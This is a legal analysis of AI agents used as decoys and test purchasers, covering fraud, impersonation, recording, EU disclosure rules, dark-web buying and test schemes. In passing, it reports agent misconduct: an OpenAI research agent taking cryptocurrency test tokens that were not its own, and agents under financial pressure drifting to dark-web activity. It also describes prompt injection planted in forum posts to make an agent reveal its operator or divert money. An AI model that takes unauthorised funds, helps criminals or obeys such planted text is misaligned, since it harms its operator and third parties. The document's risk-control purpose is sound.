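An operator can intend to deceive people without intending to defraud them, and a written protocol that forbids the agent to accept money or property helps to show that the operator didn't intend fraud. Some courts are also reluctant to call a scheme fraudulent if its only purpose is to expose wrongdoing, as one appeals court was in a case about undercover reporting.

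A decoy that takes only information from a scammer probably isn't committing wire fraud. The result is similar under English law, because the Fraud Act 2006 requires an intention to make a gain, or cause a loss, in money or other property.

### Why paying the full price is no defence

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won two contracts to restore landmarks in Philadelphia. The contracts required some of the work to go to a disadvantaged business, and he said the company would buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one. In fact, that business only passed invoices along, for a small fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

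A person who lies to get someone into a transaction can be guilty of wire fraud without meaning to cause any economic loss. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Kousisis's argument that he couldn't have defrauded a customer who had received good work at the agreed price, although the justices disagreed about the reasoning. Several federal appeals courts would have accepted his argument. The statute covers schemes to "obtain" money or property, and a person can obtain something even when they pay for it.

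Xiao and colleagues published their paper two months earlier, when the courts were still divided on this. They advised researchers to budget for the usual price of any paid service and not to use deception to avoid paying. The advice is still sound, but payment no longer rules out a criminal charge. Paying may protect researchers better against a private suit, because the civil claim for deceit requires economic loss.

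The ruling doesn't make every lie told for research a crime, because obtaining money or property must still be an aim of the scheme. It doesn't much change the legal position of a decoy that only talks. But suppose the agent answers one of the fake job offers that Pitumpe and Rahmati studied, performs the first tasks as instructed and accepts $15. It has obtained money under a false name, and the operator can't defend this by arguing that the scammer got the work he paid for. The sum is trivial and a prosecution very unlikely, but the operator can avoid the problem by instructing the agent to refuse payment.

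In the purchase case, the agent obtains goods by pretending to be an ordinary customer, and paying the dealer in full is no defence to fraud. The drug laws are a much more serious concern, however. In the platform case, opening a free account takes less from the marketplace than accepting promotional credit or a seller's payout. The operator may also learn how the marketplace detects fraud, which the marketplace could claim is confidential business information under *Carpenter*.

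The reach of *Kousisis* will depend largely on how courts define "material", which the justices left open. Kousisis favoured the usual test, which asks whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the lie. The government proposed a narrower test, which requires the lie to go to the essence of the bargain. The choice of test could decide a case about research. A company that sells subscriptions might persuade a jury that it cares who its customers are, particularly if its terms require real names, but it would find it harder to argue that a customer's name was the essence of a deal to exchange $20 for a month's access. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* calls the law on materiality "deeply unsettled".

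Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far. He imagined a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction, does excellent work and collects her pay. He wrote that she seems to have committed a federal felony under the majority's reasoning. He would require proof that the victim didn't receive what the defendant promised. His rule would protect a researcher who pays for a service and uses it normally, but no other justice joined his opinion.

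### Reducing the risk of a fraud charge

Xiao and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid obtaining anything of value, in addition to seeking permission and limiting the deception. They suggest designing tests to show only whether a system would have let the researchers in. In the platform case, an agent could stop at the account confirmation screen and never use the account. That would test the sign-up checks, but it wouldn't show whether the marketplace catches fraudulent listings.

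On ethics, they want researchers to weigh a study's value against its deception, and to rule out any study that would significantly harm bystanders. They suggest that lawyers help researchers manage risk rather than eliminate it. A lawyer may advise that a study is worth breaching a contract for, but may not advise a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal.

Free speech law also offers some help. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. In 2018, an earlier ruling in the *Sandvig* litigation recognised a constitutional interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting" one's identity to websites. But *Alvarez* left fraud unprotected, so the free speech argument works best for operators who have obtained nothing, and they already have a good defence to fraud.

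### Real people, officials and identity documents

Impersonation laws mostly protect real people. California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate an actual person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Federal identity-theft law punishes using another person's identifying details in connection with other crimes, and the aggravated form adds a mandatory two years in prison. Using an invented persona, such as a fictional bookkeeper, avoids violating both laws even if her name matches a real person's, because the aggravated offence requires the accused to know that the identity belongs to a real person. The operator loses this protection if the persona has a stranger's photograph or phone number.

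Under federal law, a person can go to prison for up to three years for pretending to be a federal officer and either acting as one or using the pretence to get something of value. The officer doesn't have to exist, so posing as a fictional FBI agent carries the same legal risk as posing as a real one. An AI agent instructed to keep a scammer talking might claim to be an investigator to frighten him. The operator should explicitly prohibit this and have software hold back any message that mentions a government post.

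Researchers who invent a person may also need false documents, because scammers and platforms sometimes ask for proof of identity. A driving licence is still false if the person it names doesn't exist. Xiao and colleagues report that courts disagree about whether a forgery must be convincing to be illegal. In 1992 a federal appeals court required a counterfeit Social Security card to be good enough to deceive an ordinary person, but in 2019 a judge in California declined to add such a requirement to the identity-fraud statute.

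They recommend borrowing from film studios, whose props look right only on camera. A card that is one-sided or the wrong weight is of little use to a criminal. But an agent normally uploads a picture, which wouldn't show either flaw. Obviously fictitious details would still help, though they may also cause the document to fail the identity check. Another research team altered only the signature and expiry date on photocopies of identity cards, because people could lawfully cover those fields anyway. An operator who can't find a similar solution should probably end the conversation when someone asks for identification.

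### Recording the conversation

The federal Wiretap Act allows a person to record a conversation they are part of without telling anyone else (one-party consent), unless they record it to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as blackmail. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for some private calls. In California, an illegal recording can lead to jail, and the person recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation.

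An agent complicates one-party consent because software can't consent. The sensible view is that the operator takes part in the conversation through the agent and consents for that side. This fits the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, although that case was about hacking law.

Saving text chats raises few legal problems, even in states like Washington that require everyone's consent to record. In *State v. Townsend* (2002), a Washington police detective posed online as a 13-year-old girl and saved a man's messages. The state's highest court held that the man had implicitly consented, since anyone who sends an email knows that a computer will store it. The same reasoning should cover a scammer's WhatsApp messages and recorded voice notes.

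Live calls carry much more risk. A voice agent usually must turn speech into text before it answers, so it may create a record even if the operator never saves the audio. If an outside company runs the model, the scammer's voice also goes to that company. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether such a company is the caller's tool or an outsider listening in.

The operator often doesn't know which state's recording law applies, because scammers fake their phone numbers. In 2006 California's highest court applied the state's rule requiring everyone's consent to a brokerage that recorded calls in Georgia, where one person's consent is enough. Other countries can be stricter. Germany punishes secretly recording private speech with up to three years in prison.

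Using only text is safest. If a call is essential, the agent could announce the recording in character. An agent posing as a bookkeeper, for example, could say that she records her calls because she forgets things. The notice that the call is being recorded is true even though the bookkeeper is fictional, and a scammer who keeps talking after hearing it has probably consented.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

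Article 50 of the EU's AI Act conflicts more directly with decoys, because it requires providers of AI systems to design them to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

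The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for, and that it must confirm it is an AI if someone asks. An organization that builds an agent for its own use counts as a provider, so a university that does this can't leave the duty to the company that trained the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the EU AI Act means.

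Human review can remove the duty, but only if people properly check the AI's messages, send them and remain the main participants in the conversation. Being able to step in isn't enough. Yao and colleagues reviewed every message, so they would have a fair argument that the duty didn't apply to them. CHATTERBOX probably wouldn't qualify once it began replying by itself.

Academic researchers have a better option in the EU AI Act's exclusion for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, and says they don't have to disclose the AI. A university decoy that only collects data for a study should qualify too. A field test can't rely on the separate exclusion for testing products before release, because that exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world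 conditions.

The word "solely" creates the same problem here as in the definitions of security research. The company behind the email system that Siadati and colleagues studied passed scammers' account details to banks and the authorities. In the EU, doing this would give the company a purpose beyond research, so it would need to rely on its human review instead. A university that wanted to share its findings with the police while the decoy was still running would face a similar question.

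The Act also exempts AI systems that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, such as the "AI-undercover agent" mentioned in the guidelines. Under the guidelines, the exemption covers only the police and other public authorities. The authorizing law must specify the purposes and include safeguards for other people. A private company that investigates scams on its own initiative doesn't appear to qualify, and neither does a public university unless a law gives it that job.

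The bookkeeper's photograph shows an invented face, so it avoids impersonation law, but it still needs a label in the EU unless the research exclusion applies. Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deep fake there must label it, and the European Commission reads the term to include realistic images of invented people who could plausibly exist. The duty doesn't cover purely personal use.

Companies that offer image generators must also mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. A careful scammer may soon be able to check in seconds whether the bookkeeper's photograph is artificial.

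A research team outside the EU can also fall under Article 50 if people in the EU receive its agent's messages. Use in the EU that the team couldn't foresee isn't enough by itself, so an American team that waits for strangers to write to its agent has a better argument that Article 50 doesn't apply than one that deliberately contacts sellers in France.

California's 2018 bot law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clear disclosure is a complete defence. A decoy that makes small talk and asks where to send money isn't selling anything. The fake listings in the platform case come much closer to violating the law because they invite people to buy, though the operator could reply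 that the aim was to test the marketplace's filters.

The table shows where it helps to invent a person.

| Law | Does an invented persona avoid it? | What still creates a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | No | Obtaining money, goods or confidential business information |
| Impersonating a real person | Yes | A real person's photograph or details |
| Impersonating an official | Only if the persona holds no office | An agent that improvises a government job |
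| False identity documents | No | Any realistic document, even in a fictional name |
| All-party recording laws | No | Live calls without notice |
| EU duty to disclose an AI | No, but research may be excluded | A second purpose, such as helping banks |
| EU duty to label deep fakes | No, but research may be excluded | Realistic generated photographs, voices or video |
| California's bot law | No, but it covers only sales and votes | Fake listings that shoppers can see |

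## Entering criminal forums and buying from them

A decoy that only collects information can usually avoid breaking fraud law. An agent that shops on a criminal market is harder to keep within the law, because the goods may be illegal to own and the seller may be someone it is illegal to pay. The closest thing to official advice is the Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), which the department's Cybersecurity Unit wrote for companies that monitor forums where criminals plan hacks and sell stolen data.

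The guidance covers only American federal criminal law and creates no legal rights. It assumes that the practitioner gathers information solely for legitimate cybersecurity purposes, which may not describe a study of what AI agents can buy. It also expressly excludes forums that trade in illicit drugs or child sexual abuse images. An operator in the purchase case can use the guidance's reasoning but can't treat it as approval to buy pills.

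### From reading to buying

Reading a criminal forum and saving its openly posted messages carries "practically no risk of federal criminal liability", provided the researcher got in lawfully. The safest way to get in is to use credentials that the forum's operators issued, and the researcher can use an invented name. Using a stolen login or a software flaw can break anti-hacking law, even though the forum belongs to criminals.

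In 2020 the department also warned that entering a forum against its rules could raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The legal risk from breaking a forum's rules is probably lower since *Van Buren* and the 2022 charging policy. However, some forums demand proof of criminal intent, such as malware or stolen personal data. An operator should not try to join these forums, because supplying either can be a crime.

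Asking general questions adds little risk, but the risk rises substantially if a post seems to invite someone to commit a crime, which many states punish as solicitation. Even an innocent question can attract the police, because investigators who watch these forums can't readily tell a researcher from a customer. The department advises practitioners to write down their plans, keep records of what they did and how they used the information, and have a lawyer check their rules of engagement. It also suggests getting to know the local FBI and Secret Service offices beforehand, partly to avoid disrupting an investigation.

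Trading information carries much more legal risk. People can be guilty of aiding and abetting if they take any step that furthers a crime, even a lawful step, intending to make the crime easier. The department cites the example of a practitioner who gives technical advice about malware, knowing that it will help forum members breach a network.

Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and the anti-hacking statute requires nothing more. Someone who only pretends to agree isn't a conspirator, but investigators will use circumstantial evidence to decide whether the person was pretending, so records matter here too. The department tells practitioners not to give forum members any accurate or useful information that could advance a crime, and to promptly report any computer crime that is under way or imminent.

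A company that buys back its own stolen data, or a client's data with the client's permission, runs little risk of prosecution. But the seller may include other people's records. The buyer should then secure those records without reading them and contact the police or the owners, without setting conditions that could look like extortion. Most federal offences involving stolen passwords and card numbers require an intent to defraud or to further another crime. But a researcher who knowingly buys strangers' records to study the market does not have the owners' permission and will have to explain why they wanted the records. Trade secrets need particular care because the owner can sue even if prosecutors decline to act.

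Buying malware or details of a security flaw is also generally legal without criminal intent. One exception is software designed mainly to intercept communications secretly, which can be illegal to possess under the Wiretap Act. The department recommends talking to the police before buying anything of that kind. It also lists practical reasons not to buy: the seller may keep the money and deliver nothing, sell further copies, spend the proceeds on more crime, or hide malware in the files.

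### What changes when an agent does the talking

The department had in mind human practitioners, who know what they have typed, but the operator of an AI agent may not know what it has written on a forum until somebody reads the transcript.

The advice to say nothing useful is especially hard for an agent to follow. Developers train language models to answer questions well, so an agent posing as a criminal might fix another criminal's malware when they complain that it doesn't work. If the operator neither wanted nor expected this, they lack the intent that aiding and abetting requires. Their legal position gets worse if a team member reads the exchange and lets the agent continue. A safer design would let the agent ask questions but hold any message containing code, passwords or technical instructions until a person has checked it.

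An agent might also agree to take part in a crime. Software presumably can't be a party to a conspiracy, so a court would look at what the operator intended. An operator who told the agent to accept whatever a hacker proposed would have trouble denying that they had agreed to the crime through the agent.

An agent could post questions in three hundred threads overnight, while a person might post three in a week. Posting at that volume looks more like soliciting, and it could waste the time of investigators who mistake the persona for a real buyer. This makes it more valuable to contact the police beforehand, although telling them about a study isn't the same as getting their permission.

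An agent that reads thousands of posts may also collect warnings of real attacks, such as a threat against a hospital. To report these promptly, the operator needs automatic alerts for such posts and someone on call to read them.

Forum members can also attack an agent through what it reads. In a prompt injection, someone plants text that the model treats as instructions from its operator, perhaps telling it to reveal who runs it or to send its money elsewhere. The department advises people to talk to cybercriminals only from systems separate from their company's network. For an agent, that should mean running on a machine with no passwords or files worth stealing.

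### Goods and sellers that a good motive does not excuse

Unlike many of the offences discussed so far, drug possession usually doesn't depend on what the buyer intends to do with the purchase. Under US federal law, it is an offence to knowingly possess a controlled substance without a prescription or other legal authority. The person must know that they have a drug, but their reason for wanting it is no defence. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. Giving the drug to a colleague for testing can count as distribution, a much more serious crime, even if the colleague pays nothing.

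Attempted possession is also an offence, so an operator can be guilty before the parcel arrives, or even if it contains something legal, such as chalk.

British law gives slightly more weight to motive. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 gives a defence to someone who takes possession of a drug to prevent another person's offence and promptly destroys it or hands it over, or who takes it to deliver it to someone entitled to hold it. This could help a researcher whose agent unexpectedly had pills sent to the office, but it would fit a researcher who ordered them much less well. The defence applies to possession, not to importing.

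Images of child sexual abuse pose an even greater legal risk to an operator, because American law prohibits intentionally accessing them online as well as possessing them. An agent that follows links around a market could load one without being told to. The operator should restrict the agent to approved pages and decide beforehand whom to call if it loads such an image.

The 2020 guidance doesn't discuss money laundering. Laundering offences mostly concern money that already comes from crime, so paying a dealer from a research budget isn't usually laundering. But American laundering law also prohibits sending clean money abroad to promote certain crimes, including drug dealing, and an operator often can't tell what country a seller is in. Receiving money through an agent carries a different risk, because the money may itself come from crime. For example, a dealer might refund a failed order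 with money from earlier drug sales.

Prosecutors have used laundering law mainly against people who run markets. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that three men accused of running the dark-web site Wall Street Market faced U.S. charges of distributing drugs and conspiring to launder money. A researcher who makes one small payment is a far less likely target.

Whether a purchase violates sanctions depends on who the seller is. The United States prohibits transactions with listed people and organizations, including some Iranian, North Korean and Russian ones. A criminal case requires a wilful violation, which is difficult to prove when the seller uses a pseudonym. However, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can impose a civil penalty under strict liability, so the buyer can be liable without knowing who the seller was. The Department of Justice suggests checking sellers against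 the Treasury's list and having a compliance programme, which may reduce the penalty.

Paying a terrorist group is more serious. A person who buys stolen data knowing that the seller belongs to a designated foreign terrorist organization commits the offence of providing material support, even if the buyer does not want to support the group's violence.

An agent could make it unclear what its operator knew. A seller might mention such a group while haggling, and the agent might pay before anyone has read the chat. The operator wouldn't have known, but American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, so a policy of not reading transcripts would be a poor defence. The agent should not be able to pay until a person has read the whole conversation.

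### A bot that bought ecstasy

The best-known precedent for such purchases is an art project. In late 2014 the Swiss artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on random goods from the dark web. The goods, which went straight on display in a gallery in St. Gallen, included ten ecstasy tablets and a scan of a bogus Hungarian passport. On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office seized everything to protect the public from the drugs, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015).

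The artists spent three months expecting to be charged with drug possession, Vice reported, but they were not charged. The authorities tested the tablets, found MDMA and destroyed them, then returned the other items, as the artists recounted in Dazed's *Police release MDMA buying online art bot without charge*. Vice counted the other twelve items as legal, although one was a passport scan, whose legality is doubtful. The artists later restarted the program, and Naked Security reported that its first new purchases were Bitcoin miners and a shirt.

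The Independent's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* quotes the prosecutor's reasons as the artists published them. The prosecutor considered possessing the ecstasy "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" and judged that the public interest in the questions raised by the work outweighed a small risk to others. A researcher could make a similar argument, since a field test can also inform the public.

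But this was one prosecutor's decision about $48 worth of ecstasy, and no court ruled on it. Other authorities needn't follow it. Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* (2015) quotes a spokesman for Britain's National Crime Agency, who called the question of criminal responsibility when a randomised program buys drugs "very unusual".

Smoljo said that the artists were responsible for everything the program did because they had run the code. In Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that randomness might not have helped them, because leaving the program running until it produced contraband "seems hard to distinguish from intent". An operator who tells an agent to buy opioid pills can't claim that the purchase was random.

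Courts treat dark-web buyers with ordinary motives differently. Amtsgericht München's *Drogenhandel im Dark Net* (2015), a press release from a Munich criminal court, describes a 21-year-old with no criminal record who bought drugs on dark-web markets, including 370 ecstasy tablets, and paid for his travels by dealing. The court gave him a suspended youth sentence of one year and three months. His dealing makes the case very different from the artists', but the court also convicted him of acquiring and importing the drugs.

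### Test purchases with permission

Academics have avoided prosecution when buying from criminals by choosing goods they could lawfully own, or services aimed at their own property. Around 2010, researchers ordered non-prescription health products, software for which they already held a site licence, and replica goods from shops advertised in spam. They told the software publisher what they were doing and worked out the protocol with lawyers. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 56 went through, and paid no more than $277 to any one sales network. These precautions made the study much safer, but meant it couldn't test prescription drugs.

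In *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues tried to hire 27 services that claimed to break into Gmail accounts. Paying someone to do that can make the customer guilty of aiding or conspiring in the break-in. The team therefore invented the victims, registered their accounts, and got Google's written permission. Lawyers for Google and the university knew about the study before it began. The ethics board decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects, partly because it measured how organizations behave.

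Ten of the services never replied, nine refused the job, and three appeared to be scams. Only five tried to get into an account. The team paid about $1,600 for five successful break-ins and bought only what it needed to show that a service worked and used consistent methods. Google then used what it had learned to find 372 accounts that three of the services had targeted over seven months. Asking for prices alone would not have revealed those accounts, which is a strong argument for letting researchers buy.

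Google could authorize access only to its own systems, and the team could easily have gone beyond that permission. One service took payment, said that it couldn't get past the code sent to the victim's phone, and suggested breaking into the mobile carrier to intercept it. Mirian and colleagues paid extra for this, but heard nothing more and saw no attempt to log in. If the seller had attacked the carrier, the researchers might have paid for an unauthorized intrusion. An AI agent told to keep negotiations moving could accept an offer like this in seconds.

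The paper identifies two legal issues, unauthorized access and Google's terms of service. It doesn't list sanctions, although most of the sellers advertised in Russian. A team repeating the study today would need to check whether sanctions apply.

AI agents have since made real purchases in lawful settings. In April 2026, 69 of Anthropic's agents negotiated over staff members' belongings, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, in an internal chat channel and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to HEAL Security. This shows that agents can complete a sale between willing parties, but buying from colleagues raises few of the problems that buying from a drug dealer does.

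The simulated experiments in *Claude Coke* suggest a risk even for operators with no interest in illicit markets. The researchers gave agents small businesses to run, many of which went bankrupt, and found that pressure to recover losses can change how an agent tries to make money, sometimes leading it to harmful options such as dark-web activity. An operator who gives an agent a budget, a browser and an instruction to make money should therefore explicitly block illicit markets.

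### The purchase case with a $200 cap

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an agent can buy counterfeit opioid pills, and limits its spending to $200. The table shows how American law applies as the test proceeds.

| Step | Likely legal position | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Reads listings on an open market | Probably lawful | Approved pages only |
| Registers under an invented name | Usually lawful | Stop if entry requires a crime |
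| Asks about prices and haggles | Uncertain; may look like solicitation | Written rule against buying |
| Accepts a price and gets a payment address | Possible attempt, if the operator means to buy | Stop here at the latest |
| Pays | Attempted possession; possible sanctions or laundering offence | No access to money |
| Receives the parcel | Possession; importing, if it came from abroad | No delivery address |
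| Sends a pill to a laboratory | Possible distribution | Legal authority for both sender and laboratory |

The test becomes unlawful when the agent pays, and perhaps sooner. An attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. If the team has told the agent to complete the purchase, accepting the price and supplying a delivery address may be enough. But if the protocol rules out buying and the agent has no money, the team is only pretending to buy and has a good defence to a charge of attempted possession. Yao and colleagues ended their Telegram conversations at roughly this point, although they were studying video chats, not drugs.

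The $200 cap doesn't change any of this, because the offence has no minimum price. A cap is still worth having for lawful test purchases, because it limits how much money reaches criminals and how much the team can lose. It should be set by limiting what the wallet holds, not by instructing the agent. Even then, an agent might look for money elsewhere. Dent (2026), in *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, reports that an OpenAI research model took cryptocurrency test tokens that weren't its own. Software developers use these tokens as play money, but an agent that took real funds could expose its operator to theft charges as well.

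The only safe spending cap for the pills is zero. The agent also shouldn't have a delivery address, because a dealer might send a free sample and the team would then possess drugs.

A test that stops at the payment address can show that an agent can find a seller and negotiate. It can't show what the pills contain or whether the seller would have delivered them, and the scams that Mirian and colleagues came across suggest that some sellers wouldn't. To learn either, someone has to complete the purchase, as Reuters did with fentanyl ingredients. A research team that wants to do this needs a licence or an arrangement with the police before the agent pays.

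## Permission granted in advance by the state

American drug law contains a safe harbor for researchers that is stronger than any in hacking law. Possessing a drug is an offence against the state, not against the person who sold it, so the state can permit it in advance without the dealer's consent. Governments have also given advance permission for a few other kinds of test, and the approach suits tests whose targets would never agree to take part.

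### Registering to hold illegal drugs

A researcher in the United States who wants to work with controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which also investigates drug trafficking. For drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted group, the researcher submits a protocol, and federal health officials assess the study's merit and the researcher's qualifications. Registered researchers must store the drugs securely, keep records, admit inspectors and renew their registration every year.

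A researcher registered with the DEA can lawfully possess controlled drugs within the terms of the registration. The DEA can also exempt the researcher from prosecution under federal, state and local law for possessing, distributing or dispensing them.

An ordinary registration still wouldn't cover the purchase case. Registered researchers normally get their drugs from other registered suppliers, and an order for fentanyl requires an official form that a dark-web seller can't complete. The exemption doesn't cover importing drugs or paying someone under sanctions. An operator would have to persuade the DEA to approve the purchase, and the agency may be investigating the same sellers. It would be easier to stop the agent once it has the payment address and have a registered laboratory analyse pills seized by police, though this wouldn't show what that seller would have sent.

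### When the government does the buying

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, runs field tests with its own undercover staff. In 2017 it reported that all 72 of its attempts to buy guns on the open web had failed, mostly because the sellers refused. On the dark web, two of seven attempts succeeded, and GAO received a rifle and an Uzi. It passed information about those purchases to law enforcement. In 2018 it reported that 20 of 47 products it had bought from third-party sellers on popular shopping sites were counterfeit.

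In a test reported in 2022, GAO used forged licences to order radioactive material from two suppliers. It paid both and then refused the deliveries, so the material went back to the sender without GAO ever holding it. The test showed that the suppliers would ship to a buyer with a forged licence. Refusing delivery wouldn't protect a drug buyer, because attempting to possess drugs is already an offence.

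The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually acts at the request of Congress and chooses its own methods. The agency whose programme is being tested can comment on a draft of the report but can't veto it. This independence is valuable because a test may embarrass the officials who would otherwise have to approve it. Outside researchers can't apply for GAO's status, so they can only suggest a test to a congressional committee for GAO to run.

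Consumer authorities in the EU have an explicit power to make test purchases, under a false identity if necessary. The power belongs to the authorities, so a university can't use it on its own initiative.

### Ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus

Private researchers sometimes obtain less formal approval. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether companies that make synthetic DNA would notice an attempt to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The team ordered disguised fragments from 38 suppliers, using a pseudonym and the name of a nonprofit that had no laboratory. Kevin Esvelt, who led the team, told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024) that 36 of the suppliers shipped DNA.

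*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports that only one of the 36 suppliers asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work. That supplier asked because it had detected part of the gene for the poison ricin, which the team had included in some orders, and it shipped the influenza fragments without comment. The test can't show how many suppliers missed the danger, since several told the team afterwards that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the fragments were legal. The team used harmless equivalents to check that the pieces could be joined, and never made the virus.

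Esvelt told the Senate that the team had acted "with FBI approval". According to the published paper, US officials approved the countries where the suppliers were located, and the orders had "the explicit awareness of law enforcement". Awareness is weaker than approval, but the difference may not have mattered, because Esvelt also testified that everything the team did was "perfectly legal". If so, the FBI didn't permit anything the law forbade. Its involvement made it less likely that an investigator would mistake the orders for preparations for an attack.

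However, Esvelt testified the year before *Kousisis*. His team had obtained goods under a false name and employer, and paying for them is no longer a complete defense to a fraud charge. A supplier that is supposed to check its customers could argue that the lie was material. A prosecution still seems very unlikely, and the contact with the FBI would be good evidence that nobody meant to defraud the suppliers.

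American courts also recognise a defence, called entrapment by estoppel, for people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal. An official who knew about a study and raised no objection hasn't given that assurance. The official must also have authority over the law in question, so an FBI agent's opinion wouldn't usually support the defence in a state prosecution. An operator who relies on informal approval should get written confirmation of the approval and the acts it covers.

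The team's police contacts said they would speak to every supplier. Several weeks after those conversations should have taken place, the team sent undisguised influenza orders to eight American companies outside the industry's main safety group, and all eight shipped them. The team also told the suppliers about its findings privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing them.

### Britain's authorized testers

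Esvelt's team could order legal fragments, but some tests can't avoid producing something illegal. Someone who checks whether an AI model will generate child sexual abuse images may commit a serious crime if it does. Even possessing the images is usually an offence, and research is not an excuse, just as journalism was not for an American reporter convicted over such images. David Hanson, a British Home Office minister, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies wanting to run these tests are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

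In November 2025 the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as authorized testers. One charity it named was the Internet Watch Foundation, which already has permission to search for abuse images online. The government also planned a group to work on data protection, the risk of leaks and researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

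Parliament put the scheme into sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under section 111, the Secretary of State "may by regulations provide defences" for people he or she has authorized to carry out technology testing. These testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether it could be used to create it. Section 112 lists the offences the defences can cover, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, sharing intimate images, and possessing manuals on child abuse. The scheme extends to the whole United Kingdom.

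These sections have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they protect no one until ministers make regulations and then authorize particular testers. In May, the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still described the defence as a "delegated power", and ministers had apparently made no regulations by early December. A company that began testing in reliance on the Act alone would still risk prosecution.

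Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but won't vote on individual testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* calls choosing testers and setting their conditions "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The regulations may let ministers charge fees, change the conditions, and suspend or withdraw an authorization. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

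The Act has no accreditation or nationality rule like the one officials proposed for Britain's hacking defence. A university could therefore qualify, although the government's announcement named only developers and charities. The Act also doesn't require the model developer's consent, so an authorized tester could download and test an open-weight model even if its developer objected. The developer of a hosted model could still close the tester's account, because the defences would cover only the listed offences.

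Ministers can change the list of offences, but this wouldn't easily turn the scheme into a safe harbor for field tests. Section 111 concerns tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material. Sending an agent to talk to a scammer or buy pills doesn't test that, so Parliament would need to create a new power.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence wasn't yet in force when the testing power took effect. People who prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a separate defence to it, and they don't need prior authorization. But the defence covers only the new offence, so someone who used the model to produce an image would need another defence for the image.

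### The gap in American law

The United States has no equivalent scheme. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test models in this way. Arkansas and some other states exempt testing in their own laws, but these exemptions don't protect anyone from federal charges.

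Developers can look for indirect evidence. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults should be presumed able to combine them. Removing either subject from the training data may not solve the problem. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that her team had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, but the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. A newer auditing method looks for harmful capabilities without producing any images, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. If it proves reliable, researchers will need official permission for fewer tests.

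Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a charging policy like the one on hacking. It could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts these would work on a large scale. Thorn's engineers currently depend on partners authorized to store and review the material, and have to wait for their feedback when a model performs badly.

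An offender could pose as a safety tester to get immunity, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. This would make abuse harder, but it would also exclude academics who want to test a model without its developer's approval, and they may have the least reason to hide a bad result.

Newser reported that Pfefferkorn repeated her appeal to Congress after a scandal over images made by xAI's Grok. The Senate passed a related bill in May 2026. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), the bill would protect only approved cloud companies that store abuse material for the police and prosecutors, so it wouldn't protect anyone testing a model.

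### Sweetie

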